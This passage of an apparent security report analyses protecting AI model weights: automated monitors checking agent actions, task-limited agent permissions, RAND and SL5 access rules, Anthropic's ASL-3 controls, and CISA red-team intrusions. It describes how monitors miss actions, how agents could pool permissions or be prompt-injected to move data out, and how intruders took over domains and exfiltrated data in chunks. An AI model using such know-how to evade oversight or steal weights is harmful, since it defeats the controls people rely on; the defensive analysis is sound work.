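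That is over 370 decisions a second. If a person needed ten seconds to judge each one, Anthropic would need more than 17,000 full-time reviewers. If all the decisions came from the 30,000 agents, each agent made one about every 80 seconds. If each decision needed a colleague's approval that took five minutes, an agent would spend almost 80% of its time waiting.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor at Anthropic checks every action before it runs, usually within seconds. It blocked about one in 47,000 actions, or roughly 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person.

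These figures show that a company can check every action automatically, but not how many harmful actions the monitor missed. A low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses many harmful actions. The figures are Anthropic's own, though *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to let independent evaluators monitor them from inside. For weight theft, the most important check is the one made before the action.

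Requiring human approval only for actions that touch the weights would reduce reviewers' workload, but perhaps not enough. If one decision in 100,000 touched the weights, people would have to review 10,000 a month, almost twice as many as the 50 administrators in the just-in-time example make in a year. Reviewers would soon approve requests without reading them. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of security analysts already suffer burnout under thousands of daily alerts, many of them false.

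### Separate identities and task-limited grants

A laboratory can give each AI agent its own identity, linked in the records to the researcher who started it. Investigators can then see which agent did what, and the laboratory can disable one agent without locking out the researcher or her other agents. A separate identity is of little use if it has all her permissions, so the laboratory has to base each agent's permissions on its task.

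Suppose she asks an agent to compare three fine-tuned models on a set of questions. The agent needs permission to query the models through the evaluation service and save the scores, but not to open the checkpoints. Its permission ends when the task does, and any agent it starts can receive only permissions that it already has. A malicious instruction hidden in one of the questions could still spoil the scores, but couldn't make the agent copy the weights.

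Limiting an access grant only by time restricts an agent less than it restricts a person, because a person takes a few actions in a four-hour window, while an agent can work through all four hours and then request another window. Linking the grant to a task also lets a human approve hundreds of actions with one decision.

Many of the tasks that laboratories give to agents don't require weight access. OpenAI's November follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. Monitoring, the task agents did best, also needs the least access of the three, since it requires only a run's measurements, such as its error rate. Launching a run means starting a job that can read and write checkpoints.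 An agent that writes serving code doesn't have to read the weights, but its code will run next to them, so someone else has to approve the code.

A laboratory that gives each of 30,000 agents its own identity can't issue their permissions by hand, so it needs a service that turns a task into a set of permissions. That service can grant access to the weights, so it belongs in Tier 0, along with anyone who can change its rules. The monitor and anyone who can edit its rules also belong in Tier 0, because a rule change could let through agent actions that the monitor would otherwise block.

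Agents with narrow permissions can also combine them. One agent may have permission to read activations and another to publish graphs outside the data tier. If they can exchange files, together they can move data out of the tier, which neither could do alone. The laboratory therefore has to check what a group of agents can do together, especially when the same person or agent started them all.

Agents also turn the weights into a point of control in the control graph. A stored file normally controls nothing, but an agent's behavior depends on the weights of the model that runs it. Someone who can alter those weights may be able to influence every agent that uses the model and, through the agents, everything their permissions cover. Everyone who can change the weights therefore belongs in Tier 0 if any of the agents has Tier 0 powers. A researcher who can only read them belongs in the data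 tier.

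## What standards ask of people with weight access, and what laboratories report

A laboratory that puts everyone who can read its weights in a data tier must still decide how many people to admit and what they can do there. In 2024, RAND proposed measures for each security level that address both questions, and in March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues drafted stricter rules for SL5. Anthropic has published an account of its own controls.

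RAND calls its lists benchmarks and says they are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". It expects to correct them, and a company may reach the same goal by other means. But a company that consistently falls short of a level's list may not withstand the attackers that the level is meant to stop.

### Three ways to use the weights at SL3

At SL2, the whole development team can have access to the weights. Anyone with access must use a hardware key for every sensitive action, or at least for any that comes more than a minute or so after the last check. The system records their actions in a log that nobody can edit. RAND warns that SL2 doesn't cover insiders, who are one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

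SL3 is the first level meant to stop insiders. Even authorized users can no longer read any copy of the weights directly unless they work on an isolated network. RAND suggests three arrangements for using the weights and a separate rule for copying them. A security team can reject or add to the three arrangements.

| Kind of access | What the person can do | Cap |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed interface | Run only functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse | No number, but only people with a concrete need |
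| Output-limited environment | Run any code, but take out very little data | 100 people |
| Isolated network | Run any code and see any output, on machines with no outside connection | 50 people |
| Copying | Make a full copy, with approval from several people each time | 20 people |

A researcher can fine-tune a model through a reviewed interface without seeing its weights. RAND suggests two functions for this. One takes the researcher's inputs and returns the final layer's output. The other carries the error signal back through the model to calculate what to adjust.

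The security team has to consider what someone could do by calling a function many times. Even a function that returns only one weight per call is a risk, because an engineer could call it in a loop until it had returned all of them. Letting researchers supply their own loss function, the formula that scores a model's errors, is also dangerous, because someone could presumably write one whose score contains the weights.

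On the isolated network, the guards have to check people as well as traffic, because anyone who brings in a storage device could copy data onto it. The arrangement depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper. RAND considers it promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to expand.

Many existing workflows fit none of the three arrangements. RAND mentions popular software for debugging and interpretability research, which gives its users the full weights. The notebook in the earlier example would fail for this reason.

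### What the caps count

The same person can have several kinds of access, so RAND's three caps allow between 100 and 170 people in total. The cap of 100 matters partly because small data allowances add up. RAND suggests that each approved researcher could take out a gigabyte a month, so 100 people could take out 1.2 terabytes a year, about the size of a frontier model in 2024. It gives 50 as an example of a suitable limit on the number of accounts with this allowance, which would halve the total. The caps also don't count AI agents working under these people's accounts.

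RAND's rule against persistent access is looser than the just-in-time access described earlier. RAND gives permissions that need periodic renewal as an example but doesn't say how often, and a permission renewed every three months is in effect a standing privilege. Another SL3 rule helps more: security staff must review sensitive actions before they run, so an intruder with an active permission still needs the reviewers to miss the theft.

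Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts access to perhaps the low tens of people. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND itself thinks better interfaces would ease the conflict, since a researcher who can only call certified functions is much less of a risk than one who can copy the weights.

### Smaller machines and slower changes at SL4

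SL4 keeps all these rules and adds protection against attackers who can break ordinary software. Devices with sensitive access must have a much smaller attack surface than a normal computer. One example RAND gives is the Chromebook, a laptop that mainly runs a browser. Such devices also produce fewer routine events, so the security team has time to investigate unusual ones.

These devices run only programs that have passed a thorough security review, unless the company has an important business need for an exception. RAND thinks popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail the review because they depend on so many outside packages. A laboratory would have to work hard to secure these platforms or build its own.

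The weights move to a physically separate setup. Requests from outside pass through hardware that can't run arbitrary code and accepts only simple requests for inference and, if necessary, training. That seems to rule out SL3's output-limited environment for anyone working from outside the setup, because that environment lets researchers upload arbitrary code.

At SL4, any change to the code that touches the weights must also wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. An intruder who controls two engineers' laptops could otherwise propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. The delay gives other people a chance to see the change and block it.

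The one-day delay helps only if someone reviews the change before it takes effect. A change that an intruder proposes at 6 p.m. on Friday could go live at 6 p.m. on Saturday without anyone else reading it. A company could prevent this by counting only working hours, or by requiring a reviewer outside the team to confirm that they have read the change. Waiting a day shouldn't stop the company from fixing security flaws in time, because RAND's SL3 deadline for critical updates is two days for personal devices and seven for production systems.

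RAND also recommends extensive screening every six months for people with weight access at SL3. At SL4, it recommends that the company add a programme comparable to the US government's for people who work with nuclear weapons. This programme would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies.

### Enclaves in the SL5 draft

The task force behind the SL5 draft wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put SL5 protections in place within six months of deciding to. The draft's first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so it leaves out many rules a finished standard would need. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people they list don't necessarily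 endorse the draft. Their contributions also aren't evidence that either company has adopted any of it.

The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", which are more isolated areas for the systems that use the weights directly. Each enclave must be in a single facility. Only software that the laboratory has tested and cryptographically signed can run there, so nobody can try out new code in a notebook.

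Prototyping takes place outside the enclaves, in the rest of the network, where code can run before full human review. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind research by AI models, which would write experiments and run them on confined machines with few privileges while their weights stay in the enclave.

An experiment that needs the weights, such as a new method of fine-tuning, has to run inside an enclave, and the laboratory has to test and sign its code before the code enters. Researchers would presumably develop the method on a small, less sensitive model first, which works only if the small model behaves enough like the large one.

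RAND is more permissive than the draft about code, even at SL5. It expects some interpretability researchers to work directly with the weights on a completely isolated network, and relies on strict control of what leaves that network. One reason for the difference is that RAND's report deals only with theft, whereas the draft also covers tampering, and controlling what leaves doesn't stop someone inside from altering a model.

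Besides the weights, the draft covers research and software that could help a rival build a comparable model, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought level 2 was a reasonable aim for research techniques. They differ partly because the draft is mainly for a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, where the methods might be worth far more to a rival state than they are today.

### Two approvers, one of them a custodian

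Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorize critical operations on protected models. For operations on the weights, at least one of the two must be a custodian, a member of the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. One reason they give for the two-person rule is that private vetting is too limited for a company to be sure that any one employee is trustworthy.

A simple calculation shows what each rule adds. Suppose each person with access has an independent 1% chance per year of coming under an intruder's control, whether through a bribe, a threat or a compromised device. If n people have access, the chance that the intruder controls at least two of them is:

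P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ − n × 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹

The last row of the table assumes that five of the n people are custodians.

| Who can authorize a copy | Risk with 20 people | Risk with 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Any one person | 18% | 63% |
| Any two people | 1.7% | 26% |
| Two people, including a custodian | 0.8% | 3.1% |

Cutting the number of people with weight access from 100 to 20 reduces the risk by a factor of about 3.5 if anyone can act alone, and by a factor of about 16 if two people have to agree. Headcount, which RAND's experts disagree about, therefore matters even more once a laboratory requires a second approver. A laboratory that can't shrink the group gains the most from the custodian rule.

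The figures assume that an intruder picks targets at random, which a state wouldn't do. If a state concentrates on the five custodians and raises the chance of controlling each one to 10%, the risk with 100 people rises from 3.1% to 28%, and the rule's advantage disappears. Custodians therefore need more protection than anyone else. RAND's SL5 list includes bodyguards and counterintelligence support for people who handle sensitive material. The table also leaves out the risk that an honest approver accepts a harmful request because it looks normal.

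### Five levels of staff

Thiergart and colleagues assign every position in the company to one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. The custodians are at the top level. The draft gives the main obligations, and a separate document defines the levels in full.

| Level | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A standard confidentiality agreement, consent to monitoring, and periodic criminal-record and account checks |
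| SenL-3 | Reports of foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with references, notice of travel, and acceptance of the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Intensive monitoring, special rules for custodians, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Both intervals are longer than the six months in RAND's SL3 list, even though SL3 is for a much weaker attacker. The two documents may refer to different checks, and the draft adds continuous monitoring between screenings.

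The rules for buildings create a harder problem. All equipment and access points for the isolated network must be in "Red Zones", shielded areas where two authorized people must be present at all times. Only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Read literally, this also applies to researchers who only prototype outside the enclaves, so a laboratory would have to give most of them the highest clearance or have a custodian accompany them all day. The first would enlarge a group that is valuable because it is small, and the second would require a great many custodians. A later version may have to separate permission to enter the room from permission to authorize operations on the weights.

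Thiergart and colleagues admit that vetting by a private company may not be enough against a state. They list this as an open question and suggest that laboratories may need classified contracts, information from government agencies or new laws. A company can ask an applicant about foreign contacts, but it can't check the answers against an intelligence agency's files.

### What Anthropic reported in 2025

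Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the controls it introduced with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, comes from Anthropic's safety policy and isn't the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic adopted the controls as a precaution because it couldn't rule out that the model needed this level of protection.

An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The access then expires automatically. This form of just-in-time access is stricter than RAND's requirement to renew permissions periodically. From the description, the second person appears to approve the access but not each action, so it has a common weakness: an intruder could wait for the approval and then use the employee's access.

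Anthropic also blocks unapproved programs on its staff's devices. It says this stops "less sophisticated malware", which is probably true. An allowlist generally checks the program file and not what an approved program does, so if a researcher's device allows Python, it may run any Python script. RAND's SL4 list is stricter and includes a security review of each program and a device that runs very few programs.

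Anthropic requires a cryptographic signature on every change to the repositories that contain weights and security infrastructure, and extra reviews of some changes. It uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially those to less sensitive files. Claude can't replace the second person that RAND asks for when the code protects the weights. Thiergart and colleagues warn that attackers may write code designed to fool AI reviewers.

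Anthropic acknowledged that its controls had exceptions and bypasses, which it was working to reduce. These could matter a great deal, because an intruder needs only one, but admitting them makes the rest of the account more credible.

| Subject | What Anthropic said in May 2025 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | A second person approves each request, and access expires | Self-reported |
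| How many people can request it | Nothing | Undisclosed |
| How long it lasts, and how often approvers refuse | Only that the period is limited | Undisclosed |
| Programs on staff devices | Only approved ones run | Self-reported |
| Exceptions and bypasses | Some exist | Self-reported, with the number undisclosed |
| Design of the ASL-3 controls | Outside auditors examined an early version and suggested important improvements | Audited, with the findings undisclosed |
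| General security management | Four certifications, including ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2 | Audited |
| Security staff | 5.2% of employees, including "security-adjacent" roles | Self-reported |
| Cloud partners | They must have equivalent controls | Self-reported |

The certifications are the best-documented item on the list, but they provide little evidence about whether a company could prevent theft by a state. Such audits mostly examine whether a company manages its security risks systematically and follows its own procedures. Anthropic also tests its systems more directly by hiring outside specialists to attack them, but it doesn't disclose in its report whether any of the specialists reached the weights.

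Anthropic has not published how many people can access its weights, so it cannot be compared with RAND's caps. It could probably publish a total such as "fewer than 100" safely, because that would tell an intruder little. It has a better reason to withhold how long access lasts and which exceptions remain, or to show them only to an auditor, because those details would be more useful to an attacker.

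### Who counts as a "sophisticated" insider

Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect the weights from most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and its own employees. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically target the company and about ten other groups with comparable means. A policy change that same month also excluded "sophisticated" insiders.

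Anthropic classifies insiders by their access to the systems that process model weights, regardless of skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access, and a basic insider has neither. A new researcher who can request access for an afternoon is therefore sophisticated, while an expert hacker in the finance department with no such access is basic. Anthropic is right to count people who can request access as well as those who already have it, but it then excludes all of them from the standard's scope.

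Anthropic's reason for the outside groups was that it expected testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm they could already do. It gave no separate reason for the insiders, but promised to strengthen these protections for higher levels. An employee later said publicly that the danger from models of this kind came mainly from individual terrorists and small groups, so stopping most opportunistic attackers was enough. He added that the company already had its own reasons to limit access to a few well-vetted people.

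That argument is reasonable if insiders would keep a stolen model to themselves, but weaker if they might sell or publish it, because a terrorist could then get a copy without attacking Anthropic.

ASL-3's exclusion of insiders with significant access also affects protection against attackers the standard does cover, because a criminal who takes over an insider's device can act with that person's permissions. Requiring a second approver helps against the criminal and the insider. RAND's SL3 covers those insiders, and its caps and interfaces are aimed at them. A laboratory could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall well short of SL3.

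### The dispute over cloud providers

In late 2025, a critic publicly argued that Anthropic was breaking its own standard. Anthropic had promised to protect the weights from corporate espionage teams, but Claude ran in data centres owned by Amazon and Google, and would soon run in Microsoft's too. The critic reasoned that if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, the company's own team could get almost unlimited physical access to the machines and, if competent, extract the weights.

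The critic thought such a theft was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year at about 6%. He didn't call Anthropic's choice reckless, but he complained that the written promise covered these companies and that Anthropic probably couldn't keep it.

Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partners. He later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders answered the objection. That is true only if a cloud provider's staff can count as "insiders" of Anthropic, which the critic thought few readers would assume. The critic estimated that the standard would then exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people, when he and others had expected 50 to 100.

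The employee who had defended the exclusion took the same position at first, pointing out that official definitions of insider threat can include people outside a company's own staff. He then narrowed it, saying he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorized access to the weights and didn't know why the policy referred to access to the systems that process them. He thought the standard covered a provider's staff who could reach the machines but had no authorization, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. He said this was his impression and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

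The narrower reading resolves the complaint about wording but makes the technical question harder to avoid, because most data-centre staff would be attackers whom Anthropic had promised to stop. Another participant argued that Anthropic could keep that promise. Amazon designed its cloud servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and an outside security firm found no gaps in the design that would undermine this claim. The critic replied that people with unlimited physical access to a machine have a long history of defeating such protections.

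The critic has the better case on the wording, because Anthropic attached its definition of insiders to the phrase "internal employees" and listed third-party environments separately. It is much less certain that Anthropic broke its promise. The critic inferred the weakness from what is generally known about data centres and didn't show that anyone could extract the weights from these ones. Anthropic based its defence on controls it wouldn't describe. An independent test could settle the question if it gave a skilled team physical access to one of the provider's servers while it was running a model.

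## Evidence on whether these controls stop state operators

An independent attack exercise could settle the dispute over Anthropic's cloud partners, and such exercises would also be the best way to learn whether tiers, dedicated workstations and just-in-time access stop a state's intelligence service. No AI company appears to have published the results of one, so most of the evidence comes from intrusions and exercises at other organizations.

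### Why good evidence is scarce

In an ideal study, researchers would take a large group of similar companies, give these controls to a random half, and count the thefts by states in each half over a year. If p₁ is a company's yearly chance of theft without the controls and p₂ is its chance with them, the number of companies needed in each half is roughly:

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

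Suppose the controls cut the yearly chance of theft from 2% to 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study would need about 2,300 companies with the controls and 2,300 without. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and the study would miss any undiscovered thefts.

Exercises need far fewer companies because the attack always takes place. If a skilled team reached its target in 90% of ordinary networks and 50% of networks with the controls, about 17 exercises in each group would probably reveal the difference. A government could afford that, but companies need months to build access tiers, so few would let researchers decide at random whether they build them.

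Reports on real intrusions are the most common evidence, but they come almost entirely from networks where something went wrong. This is because victims and governments choose what to publish, and an attack that a tier rule stops early may look like one failed login among thousands. The reports can show how an intruder got past a control, but not how often the control works, and many don't mention which controls the victim had.

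### What state intruders did

Volt Typhoon is a hacking group that the US government attributes to the Chinese state. It usually gets into a network through a flaw in a firewall or similar device, according to *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure* (2024), a joint advisory by CISA, the NSA, the FBI and allied agencies. It then obtains an administrator's credentials, signs in to a domain controller over remote desktop and copies the directory's database of password hashes. It rarely needs malware inside the network because Windows' own tools are enough. At one victim it probably copied the database from three domain controllers over four years, and it kept footholds at some victims for at least five years.

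In one case, the firewall held a domain administrator's account. The tier rules forbid this because it lets the firewall's administrators control the directory. With just-in-time access, the stolen account would have had no administrative privileges most of the time, though an intruder who stays for years can wait until it gets them. A domain controller that accepted administrative logins only from PAWs would have refused the remote desktop session. CISA recommends all three measures but doesn't report whether any victim had them.

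At another victim, the intruders opened a remote session on a network administrator's computer and apparently took his browsing history. About four months later they came back for the file of passwords saved in his browser and the key that decrypts it. A PAW would probably have held little of this data. The group also extracted records of successful logins, and may have avoided using stolen credentials outside working hours so as not to trigger alerts. An intruder who studies login records could learn when administrators normally elevate their privileges, and act then.

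These cases are much better evidence of what happens without the controls than with them. Some of the victims were small organizations with limited security, and the group was preparing for sabotage rather than stealing large files.

In the SolarWinds attack, Russia's foreign intelligence service put malicious code into an update of SolarWinds' network-monitoring program, Orion, and about 18,000 customers installed it. At some of them, the intruders then stole the key that the login server used to sign tokens, which let them log in to cloud services as any user without a password or second factor. Treating the monitoring and login servers as Tier 0 would have limited which other systems could reach them. Blocking the monitoring server's internet access would have helped more than an allowlist, because an allowlist that trusted SolarWinds would have let the signed update run.

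Midnight Blizzard, a group linked to the same Russian service, got into Microsoft's corporate email in late 2023 through a test account. Microsoft disclosed that the group guessed the account's password and that the account had no second factor. The group then took over an old test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, created more applications and gave them access to mailboxes. In the control graph, this was a path from a test system to senior executives' mail. Microsoft's locked-down administrative workstations couldn't prevent this, because applications can log in without using a workstation.

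A 2025 case is closer to the theft of model weights. In October, F5, an American maker of network equipment, disclosed that a state-backed intruder had kept long-term access to its product development systems and downloaded files, including some source code. Its initial disclosure didn't explain how the intruder got in or which access controls were in place. The case therefore confirms that states steal valuable engineering files from technology companies, but it doesn't show whether tiers or PAWs would have stopped this theft.

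### Five exercises and five lost domains

CISA runs red-team exercises, in which its staff attack an organization with permission. These exercises are more informative than incident reports because the attackers also describe what failed. CISA attacked a large infrastructure operator in 2022. In 2023 it spent five months imitating a state's hackers at a federal agency (CISA, 2024). CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in November 2024, covers an exercise at another infrastructure operator. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports on two exercises that CISA ran at the same time.

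| Target | What gave the team the domain | What stopped or slowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure operator, 2022 | Ordinary users were administrators of a server from which the team could capture the domain controller's ticket | A second login factor blocked one sensitive system, and time ran out on another |
| Federal agency, 2023 | A domain administrator signed in to a shared jump server | The team couldn't cross from one part of the network to another without credentials |
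| Infrastructure operator, published 2024 | A certificate file with no password lay on a shared drive | The team found no path to the industrial equipment |
| Government services body, published 2026 | A faulty setting let ordinary users request an administrator's certificate | Nothing reported |
| Water utility, published 2026 | A password lay in plain text on a server that distributes software | Defenders isolated the first machines, and a server without internet access blocked one payload |

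The team took over the Windows domain every time. CISA says this is not unusual in its exercises and that few defenders can secure and monitor the directory quickly. In a separate penetration test, a week of external attacks and a phishing attempt failed, but CISA then took over the domain from inside by several routes. NSA and CISA also list improper separation of user and administrator privileges among the ten most common misconfigurations in their assessments and investigations.

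None of the five organizations seems to have had complete tiers, so the exercises mostly test partial ones. The federal agency is the most useful example. Its workstation administrators had their own jump servers, but its server and domain administrators sometimes shared one. The red team started from a phished employee's workstation and searched the file servers, where it found a list of service account passwords left by a former employee. Two of the accounts had kept the same passwords for over eight years. With these accounts, the team reached a management server, stole a server administrator's credentials and took over the jump server. When a domain administrator signed in there, the team stole the session token and soon had the credentials for the whole domain.

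The rule against signing in to a lower tier would have forbidden that last login. But separate jump servers alone wouldn't have protected the agency, because one of the accounts on the list already had domain administrator rights over the parent domain. Tier rules are less effective when a company doesn't know where all its privileged credentials are.

An identity-management product at the agency blocked pass-the-hash and the equivalent attack with Kerberos tickets. The team got around it by using the plain passwords of accounts that the agency had never enrolled in the product, and by taking over the sessions of people who were already logged in. The agency could have prevented the use of those passwords by enrolling every account. Session takeover is another case of the waiting-intruder problem, and preventing it requires a clean device.

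Partial measures also failed to stop the team in the 2024 exercise. The operator gave its administrators separate accounts for privileged work, which CISA praised, and the team couldn't crack the password of any of the 115 service accounts it targeted. The team still gained control of a domain controller about two weeks after getting in, using a certificate it had found that let it log in as a server without a password.

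### Management software and administrators' workstations

The exercises support the earlier warning about managing PAWs through the same service as ordinary laptops. In 2022 the team found an account's credentials in a script on the server that managed the operator's devices. The team gave that account the right to create policies, then made an administrator's workstation download the team's program and run it with full control, without the administrator having to click on anything. CISA concluded that device-management systems need extra restrictions and monitoring. After the 2026 exercises, Paganini reports, it advised organizations to treat them as Tier 0.

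In the 2024 exercise, the team's targets included workstations that administrators used on several sensitive networks, some of which the team could not reach. The team recognized these workstations by their shared name prefix. It took over the servers that managed most of the organization's Windows computers, and then each workstation it had targeted. A separate workstation therefore gave little protection once an intruder controlled the ordinary domain.

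The team then waited several weeks for someone to carry one of the workstations to another network, where the team's program on it could contact them from inside that network. No connection came, and CISA couldn't tell whether the workstations had stayed where they were or the other networks had blocked the connection. If the networks had blocked it, network restrictions worked after the workstation's own defences had failed.

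### What held

Credentials that work in only one part of a network can stop an intruder from leaving that part. At the federal agency, the team first broke into a group of Solaris servers, which were separate from the agency's Windows network, and eventually had full control of all of them. It found no credentials that worked on the Windows network, so it had to start again with phishing. CISA thought a real attacker might have got into the Windows network by guessing weak passwords for long enough.

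This is good evidence for separation, but the barrier protected only the Windows side. The team had months of access to sensitive databases on the Solaris servers. The barrier would not have protected an AI company's weights if they were in the part of the network that was compromised first.

The second login factor that protected a sensitive system in 2022 is harder to judge because the exercise ended before the team could try to get around it. For the other sensitive system, the team planned to reuse a connection that an administrator had already opened and authenticated, so it wouldn't have needed to log in. The system trusted a range of internet addresses that belonged to a cloud provider, and the team rented one. CISA had three months for the whole exercise, and a state could take much longer.

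Isolation did best in the 2024 exercise, where the team never found a path to the network with the industrial equipment. But the team took over the computer of someone who monitored that equipment, found a password in the person's files and opened the monitoring screen. An attacker can therefore reach part of an isolated system through the people who use it, just as an attacker can reach model weights through researchers.

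At the water utility, the team found a route to the industrial network through a jump server and logged in to the machine at that network's edge. The machine had no internet access, so the team's program couldn't run. This gave the defenders time to cut the machine off, though it didn't close the route.

### Defenders who respond

The two exercises published in 2026 come closest to a controlled comparison. WaterISAC's *CISA's Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary from the water sector's security body, calls the methods nearly identical. The water utility's security team isolated the first compromised machines within minutes, while the government services body never noticed the attack. Its staff were receiving thousands of false alerts. They looked at some alerts the red team caused, but couldn't work out who owned the system involved and marked them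 as false. The red team read the security staff's email and recorded their keystrokes to check that nobody suspected anything.

Yet both organizations lost control of their domains, partly because of how exercises work. When the water utility shut the team out, CISA continued from an assumed foothold to test the remaining defences. In the 2024 exercise, the defenders cut the team down to four machines, but the organizers later asked the defenders to watch without interfering. A real intruder might have had to start again both times, so the final results understate what active defenders can do.

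Other features of the exercises make defenders look better than they would against a state. The 2023 team left the logs intact, whereas Volt Typhoon deletes selected entries. The teams also had only months to work and had to stay within the law. Nobody knows whether these biases outweigh the ones that make defenders look worse.

Detection was also the only control in these exercises that responded to large transfers, but it was unreliable. In 2022 nobody reacted when the team sent out a gigabyte of mock data. In 2023 a bug in one of the team's programs produced 8 gigabytes of continuous traffic in an afternoon, and nobody noticed. At that rate an intruder could send out a terabyte of weights in 125 afternoons. In 2024 a filter probably blocked the first attempt to send a gigabyte, but the team split the data into 100-megabyte blocks and got it all out. The defenders cut the connection hours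 later, which was too late to stop the gigabyte but could have stopped a transfer of terabytes.

### The cloud route

The 2026 exercises also tested whether an attacker could move from the directory to the cloud. Neither organization applied login policies to the identities that applications use, which let the team read email at both. At the water utility, the team found a disabled account that owned an application with permission to read and send everyone's mail. It enabled the account, took its credentials from the directory and added a new secret to the application. The team could then open any employee's mailbox from the public internet.

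This path is nearly the same as the one in Naunheim's "Group Sync" example, and it closely resembles what Midnight Blizzard did to Microsoft. Since three independent accounts describe the technique, it is unlikely to be a rare accident. The utility's defenders noticed the unusual number of requests only after the team was in the cloud.

### A former attacker's account

Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, told the USENIX Enigma security conference in January 2016 that state hackers succeed mostly by being patient and learning a network better than the people who run it. He said they rarely need a secret software flaw to get into a large company's network, because there are usually easier and less risky ways in. He described administrators' credentials as a main target and recommended limiting privileges, dividing up networks, and logging traffic and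 having someone read the logs.

Joyce had direct knowledge that no defender has, and CISA's exercises support what he said about stolen credentials. But his agency also had a duty to protect American networks and its own methods, so he had good reason to recommend measures that stop other countries and no reason to reveal which measures the NSA could defeat. His talk is evidence that these controls make a state operator's work harder, but it does not show that they stop a state operator.

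### Insurance figures

In a 2023 analysis, the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their cyber incidents. Privileged access management was among the controls most strongly associated with fewer incidents. Unlike incident reports, insurance data includes companies that had no incidents.

The association may be due in large part to the kind of company that buys such tools. Suppose half of all companies are careful and have a 2% yearly chance of an incident, while the other half are careless and have a 6% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the careful companies and 20% of the careless ones use privileged access management, and that it has no effect on incidents. Its users would still have a yearly incident rate of 2.8%, against 5.2% for everyone else, so the control would appear to cut incidents almost in half.

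Clients also supply the answers themselves, and a company that wants cheaper insurance may overstate its controls. A larger problem for judging defenses against states is that criminals cause most insured incidents. A criminal who finds one company difficult can usually attack another, so a control that delays him by a few days may be enough to stop him. A state that wants one particular model has few substitutes and will keep trying.

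### AI attackers on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in some of its attempts. That network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alert.

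The result shows that a model can chain together the kind of steps that CISA's teams took by hand, but not that it would have got past the water utility's security team. Designers also build a range with a path to the goal, so completing it is weak evidence of how a model would do against a network whose owner has used tiers to remove that path.

AI attackers will probably matter most where companies have only partly adopted these controls. People take a long time to search thousands of shared files for a forgotten password, but a model could do it in many networks at once. A single shared jump server or unenrolled account would be a more serious weakness than it is now. Running the same cyber range with and without tiers, and with defenders present, would provide some of the missing evidence cheaply, because nobody has to rebuild a real company's network.

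### Raising the price or moving the attack

Even if tiering won't keep a determined state out, its supporters can argue that it makes the state use rarer methods. Every red team in the CISA exercises could take over the domain with credentials and configuration mistakes it found along the way. In a well-tiered network, an intruder might instead need an unknown flaw in a hypervisor or in the PAW's software. Such flaws are expensive, and using one risks exposing it, which would let the manufacturer fix it for everyone. Volt Typhoon's behaviour fits this argument. The group can find unknown flaws and has used them to get into networks, but once inside it relies mainly on valid passwords, presumably because they work.

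Critics can argue that state operators blocked by access tiers will get in another way, such as through an identity provider, a supplier or an employee. SolarWinds and Midnight Blizzard show that these routes exist, but nobody has established that the victims had closed the ordinary routes first, so the incidents don't show that tiers push attackers towards the alternatives.

The two positions are compatible. If an attacker has n routes to the weights, with costs c₁ to cₙ, and picks the cheapest, the cost of the attack is:

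C = min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Suppose a state could steal the weights through the directory for $200,000, through a supplier for $2 million or through an insider for $3 million. If tiering raises the cost of the directory route to $5 million, the state will use the supplier instead, and the attack will cost ten times as much. Spending more on tiering won't raise that cost further until the company also makes the supplier route more expensive. Even $2 million is well within the $10 million that RAND assumes for an OC4 operation.

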